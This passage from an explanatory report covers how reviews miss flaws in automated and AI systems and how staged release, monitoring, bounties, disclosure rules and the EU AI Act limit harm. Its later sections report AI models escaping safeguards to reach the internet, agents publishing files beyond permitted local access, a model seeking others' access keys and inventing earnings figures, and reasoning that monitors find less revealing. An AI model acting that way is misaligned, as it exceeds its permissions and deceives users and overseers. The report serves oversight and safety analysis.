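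Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The addition shows that such a check was possible, but not that anyone had promised one before the strike.

Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…*, June 2026).

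Most of the detail about the investigation comes from one set of interviews. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits the same account to Bloomberg, so the two articles don't confirm each other. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

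If the officials are right, someone noticed the problem years earlier, but the warning never reached the people who chose the target. That would be a failure at the fourth escape point, but it would have happened in the handling of intelligence. No public evidence shows what reviewers tested in Maven before the war, whether they were supposed to check for old data, or whether the software did anything its designers didn't intend. Without those facts, nobody can conclude that a pre-launch review missed a flaw.

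### What AI adds

Two of these cases happened without a modern AI model, and the rest could have. But AI can make each step from flaw to disaster more likely.

Missed flaws can cause disasters partly because many organisations may use the same model. If 500 ambulance services each buy a different call-ranking tool, and each tool has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, about 25 services will have a flawed tool. The other 475 can carry on when those tools fail. If all 500 tools are built on the same model, there is a 95% chance that none has the flaw and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed tools is still 25, but if all of them fail, no neighbouring service can take over the calls. Patients who share an unusual trait, perhaps an accent, would also get the same wrong answer whichever service they called. However, a single good repair to a shared model can reach every copy.

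Investigators take longer to recognise a flaw when the system's behaviour is hard to inspect. Once Hager had reproduced the Tyler overdose, AECL could find the faulty lines in its program and explain them. Uber's software kept separate records of what it detected, how it labelled each object and what it predicted, so the NTSB could reconstruct to a tenth of a second how the pedestrian's label changed. Some newer driving systems use one large network to turn camera images into steering commands. Investigators could replay a crash on such a system and see what it did, but they might never learn why. It would be hard to tell whether a repair had removed the flaw or only changed the system's behaviour in that one scene.

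Operators also come to trust a system that is usually right. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and reports that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A more accurate tool can therefore improve safety by less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose, using invented figures, that the emergency-call tool misranks one call in ten. Dispatchers will be wary and might catch 90% of the mistakes, which leaves 10 bad rankings in 1,000 calls. If an improved version misranks only one call in 100, dispatchers might become less careful and catch only 20%, which leaves eight bad rankings and makes patients only slightly safer. Real dispatchers may stay more alert, but a review that tests the tool and the dispatchers separately would miss the effect.

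Constant false alarms can lead people to stop checking, just as long periods of success can. The Therac-25 failed often, and one clinic saw about 40 minor malfunctions on some days. The operator at Tyler had learned to treat error messages as unimportant, and she had understood from her training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

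People studied these cases because they ended in disaster and records existed. The cases can show how a missed flaw leads to harm, but not how often. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Dividing its two accidents by its number of patients would give a rate for a hospital that became famous because of those accidents, and that rate would be a poor guide to the other ten machines.

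This selection also distorts the apparent causes. A crash recorded second by second is explained in detail, while the death of a patient because a tool ranked him eighth may be attributed to a late ambulance. The study of medical devices is the only one here that starts from a full list of systems, and it counts recalls rather than injuries. A true failure rate would have to include flawed systems that never hurt anyone, such as the Therac-20 in Chicago that kept blowing its fuses.

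## After launch: finding and limiting what the review missed

Within a few weeks of launch, a widely used system has usually handled more cases than its reviewers tested, and some of the flaws they missed begin to appear. How much harm these flaws do depends partly on choices the team made before launch, such as how many people get the system at first and whether anyone can switch it off.

### Releasing in stages

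In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small group of users and looks for problems before giving it to a larger group. If a failure happens at random once in 10,000 uses, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Uses | Chance that the failure has appeared | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 1 |
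| 30,000 | about 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 10 |

An ambulance service with 1,000 calls a day would need a month to reach the number of calls in the third row. A first day without this failure is weak evidence, because nine times out of ten it wouldn't have appeared yet. Staff also have to notice the failure when it happens. If they recognise only one in five, they need 150,000 calls for a 95% chance of catching one, and by then the tool will have failed about 15 times.

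Staging also limits how many people a flaw reaches while investigators look for the cause. Suppose 30 such services want the tool, and investigators need ten days after the first failure to find the cause and switch the tool off. If all 30 start together, the first failure comes within hours, on average, and about 30 more follow before investigators switch the tool off. If one service starts alone, the first failure comes after about ten days, and only about one more follows.

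Some flaws won't appear in a small first stage, however carefully people watch. A leap-year mistake appears only on 29 February, and a queue that slows down under heavy load works normally until the service is busy. Some harm also takes time to notice. For example, a person refused a loan because of a faulty credit score may take months to find out why. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum number of weeks for each stage, as well as a minimum number of uses. An update in the middle of a stage restarts the count, because the earlier uses tested a different version.

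### What monitoring has to record

The man with chest pain waits in eighth place while the telephone software files his daughter's call as a duplicate. If the service records only the first call and the ambulance's arrival time, his death looks like the result of a late ambulance. To find the flaw, an investigator needs the second call, the reason the software merged it, the man's place in the queue at each moment, the software version, and what the dispatcher saw and did. The investigator also needs to know what happened to the patient, which the hospital may learn only days later. Somebody therefore has to arrange, before launch, for the service and the hospital to connect their records.

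Checking a random sample of calls is a poor way to find rare failures. A doctor who reviews 50 calls a week would need almost four years, on average, to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 calls. The doctor would do better to start with calls where something looks odd: a second call about the same patient, a dispatcher who overruled the tool, or a patient who turned out much sicker than the ranking implied. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because it can catch failures whose signs nobody thought to look for.

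Detailed records also let people search later for problems they didn't know about at the time. In September 2026, after OpenAI's newest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, a retrospective review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected, according to the New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. Many monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. This may be getting harder, as Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning can reveal. Records of what a model did, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent, don't depend on its reasoning being informative.

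### Making withdrawal possible

OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users in about a day, because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. A company that lets people download a model can't withdraw it this way, because it can't delete their copies.

Withdrawing a faulty update doesn't always undo its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rules after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand.

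If the emergency-call tool is withdrawn, dispatchers go back to ranking the queue themselves. This is easy in the first week but much harder after two years, when the service may have hired fewer dispatchers and the newest have never worked without the tool. The service could switch the tool off for an hour every month, at a quiet time, to check that dispatchers can still cope. It should also decide beforehand who may switch the tool off at night without asking anyone, because a dispatcher who has to find a manager first will probably wait for more evidence of a problem.

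### Why a repair needs its own review

Programmers often get repairs wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for flaws found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were wrong and affected users. At those rates, the chance that at least one of ten independent fixes is wrong is between 80% and 94%. Fixes for concurrency flaws were wrong most often, at 39%. In these flaws, which include the Therac-25's typing flaw, parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other.

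These figures are old, and developers now have better automated tests, but security patches still often leave part of a weakness in place. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, counted 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers were exploiting in the first half of 2022, and at least nine were variants of previously patched flaws. That proportion isn't a failure rate for patches, because attackers look for incomplete ones.

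A serious flaw may also take several repairs. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* gives the dates for a flaw that the company reported in OpenAI's coding agent on 16 December 2025. OpenAI issued a quick fix a week later, another fix on 22 January and further protections on 30 January. It classified the flaw as critical only on 5 February. Closing the case in December would have left out the January changes, though those changes don't prove that the first fix was wrong.

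Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the wrong fixes came from programmers who had never worked on the files before. This suggests that, although someone new to the code can help find flaws, a repair also needs a reviewer who knows what else the code affects. That reviewer should check the original failure and close variants of it, then rerun the old tests.

Retraining an AI model is a harder case, because nobody can list everything the change affects. A team that trains the emergency-call tool to take whispering callers more seriously might find that it now ranks every quiet caller too high, pushing other patients down the queue. So it is safest to treat a retrained model as a new system, with the full set of launch tests and another staged release. If patients are in danger in the meantime, switching off the affected feature is usually safer than rushing out a repair.

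### Bug bounties and two reports to OpenAI

Outsiders find some of the flaws that a company's own monitoring misses. Many technology companies encourage them with a bug bounty, a payment to researchers who report a vulnerability instead of exploiting or selling it. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, payments are typically thousands of dollars and, rarely, millions. A bounty also has a scope, because the company sets rules about which systems people may test and what they may do there.

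In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. They combined a flaw in that software's image-processing component with a weakness in how people signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Developers had corrected the image-processing code a year earlier, but the correction hadn't reached the copy that Discourse used. From an employee's account, the researchers could propose a change to OpenAI's internal code, and they stopped after making one harmless proposal as proof.

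They used Anthropic's models for much of the work. CBS News reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the forum software but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the attack worked the next day. A review that had correctly judged the flaw too difficult to exploit would have been out of date within a day.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. It limited what the forum's sign-in allowed and cancelled the affected sessions, so that a break-in at the forum would no longer give access to people's ChatGPT accounts. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later and also isolated its image processing from the rest of the software.

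Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, was personally less friendly at first. DT Next reports that he wrote it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and on 1 September OpenAI paid them $6,500. It added that its bounty rules explicitly excluded the forum and that the payment was only for the weakness on OpenAI's side. A company has good reason to exclude a supplier's servers, since it can't freely permit strangers to attack them, and entering employees' accounts puts private data at risk. But the exclusion left the easiest way in outside the bounty programme. OpenAI and Discourse could have arranged a joint test of the forum.

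The second report came in September from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies the security of Apple computers. The foundation found that a malicious program already running on a Mac could take control of the ChatGPT app, read the user's whole conversation history and act through the app. The danger is limited because an attacker would first have to get malicious software running on the computer, and Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before OpenAI fixed it. OpenAI listed the fix on 25 September.

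Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, told The New York Times that the report had stalled in the bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded well. The foundation received $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw. By early October, he had submitted another report, which OpenAI was still reviewing.

Hacktron's researchers used the official channel and also wrote to friends at OpenAI. Someone without such friends might have waited longer, which is worrying if the most useful outsiders are people the company doesn't know. AI tools have made delays worse by producing more reports than many teams can check. A company could measure its delays by sending a realistic report through its own programme every few months, under an unfamiliar name, and timing the reply.

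Bounties work best for flaws that a researcher can demonstrate. A paramedic who suspects that the emergency-call tool underrates patients with a certain accent has no exploit to show and probably doesn't know that the bounty exists. The ambulance service needs a simpler channel for such concerns, staffed by someone who can look up the calls.

### OpenAI's disclosure process and aviation's rules

Fixing a flaw at one company doesn't help other companies that have the same flaw and don't know it. Hospitals with Therac-25 radiation therapy machines were in this position when each heard that no other hospital had reported an overdose.

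On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary process for telling the public when its models behave in ways it didn't intend. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six incident reports. In one case, agents that were supposed to use only local files put a workbook on the public internet to share it with each other. In another, a model searched online for other people's access keys, failed to get the earnings figures a user wanted, and made up the figures. One incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard about it.

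Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI intends to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, go on a slower track, which has no fixed timetable according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who are overruled on disclosure can appeal to senior leaders.

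OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slow track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The process therefore sets no deadline for reporting the kind of incident that did the most to prompt it. The reason is that publishing details before the other organisation has repaired its systems could help attackers. A deadline for a short first notice would avoid most of that risk.

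Aviation has had compulsory reporting for decades. In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure, even if nobody was hurt. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 covers a wider range of events and is easier to compare with OpenAI's process.

| | OpenAI's process | European aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to report | The company | The law, which lists kinds of event |
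| Who receives the report | The public | The national aviation authority |
| First deadline | 6 or 12 business days, or none for complex cases | 72 hours for staff to tell their employer, and 72 more for the employer to tell the authority |
| Deadline for the analysis | None for complex cases | First results within 30 days, final results normally within three months |

OpenAI's process is more open in one way, because most aviation reports stay confidential. In most cases, European law protects people from punishment for honest mistakes they report, which makes them more willing to report. The main difference is that airlines must report every listed event, even an embarrassing one. An authority that receives every airline's reports can also notice that the same part has failed at five of them. OpenAI warns that its reports are individual cases and don't show how often its models misbehave.

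AI companies must report some incidents. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to people. But some incidents don't clearly fit either category. One example, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, is when OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages to each other. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events either. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

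### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply before and after launch. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements.

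For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including ranking emergency calls, the provider does this assessment itself. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may need an outside assessor. AI in a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure, which may involve an outsider. If the provider of the emergency-call tool wrongly believes that every caller can speak, its self-assessment will probably contain the same mistake.

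After launch, the provider must follow a plan for monitoring the system and must correct, withdraw or recall it if it no longer meets the rules. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a probable link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines help only if someone suspects the system, and nobody will report the man's death if the ambulance service blames traffic for it.

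The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 leaves these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to listed uses, such as ranking emergency calls |
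| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other older systems are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model range, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. This spares companies from reassessing products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would remove a dangerous flaw.

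The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The bill probably would not cover an ordinary ambulance tool.

### When the first failure is too many

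Staged release finds a flaw by letting it cause a failure, so a team that wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure has to accept a 95% chance that it happens. That may be reasonable if the failure is a garbled invoice, but it is unacceptable if the first failure could poison a town or let an AI system copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

Such a system needs a barrier that works even when the AI is completely wrong. Suppose an AI tool sets the chlorine dose at a water plant once an hour, and 3,000 clean tests show that it orders a dangerous dose less than once in 1,000 decisions. A mechanical valve limits the flow whatever the tool orders. Engineers can safely test the valve by ordering an overdose into a closed tank 30,000 times. If the valve never fails, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A poisoning requires both the tool and the valve to fail, so if they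 fail independently, these limits allow about one poisoning in 10 million decisions, or one in roughly 1,100 years at a single plant. Across 1,000 plants with the same equipment, that is nearly one a year, so the plants would need another barrier, perhaps a downstream sensor that shuts the outlet.

The calculation fails if the valve gets its readings from the same faulty sensor as the tool, or if somebody disables the valve because it interferes with normal work, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency brakes. The barrier therefore needs its own monitoring and practice runs. If nobody can build a barrier and test it safely, the system shouldn't be launched, even if its test record is clean. People would go without its possible benefits, but they could still get them later if someone finds a safer design.

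A patient's death is irreversible too, so under the strictest reading no ambulance service could ever change how it ranks calls. But human dispatchers already make fatal mistakes, and a bad ranking usually endangers one patient at a time. A service could reasonably start by having dispatchers rank every call themselves and compare their ranking with the tool's before the tool's ranking makes anyone wait. The decision is harder for systems whose worst failure nobody can describe with confidence. Whoever lists the losses at the start of a review should mark the ones that nobody could undo, and should treat real uncertainty about a loss as a reason to mark it.
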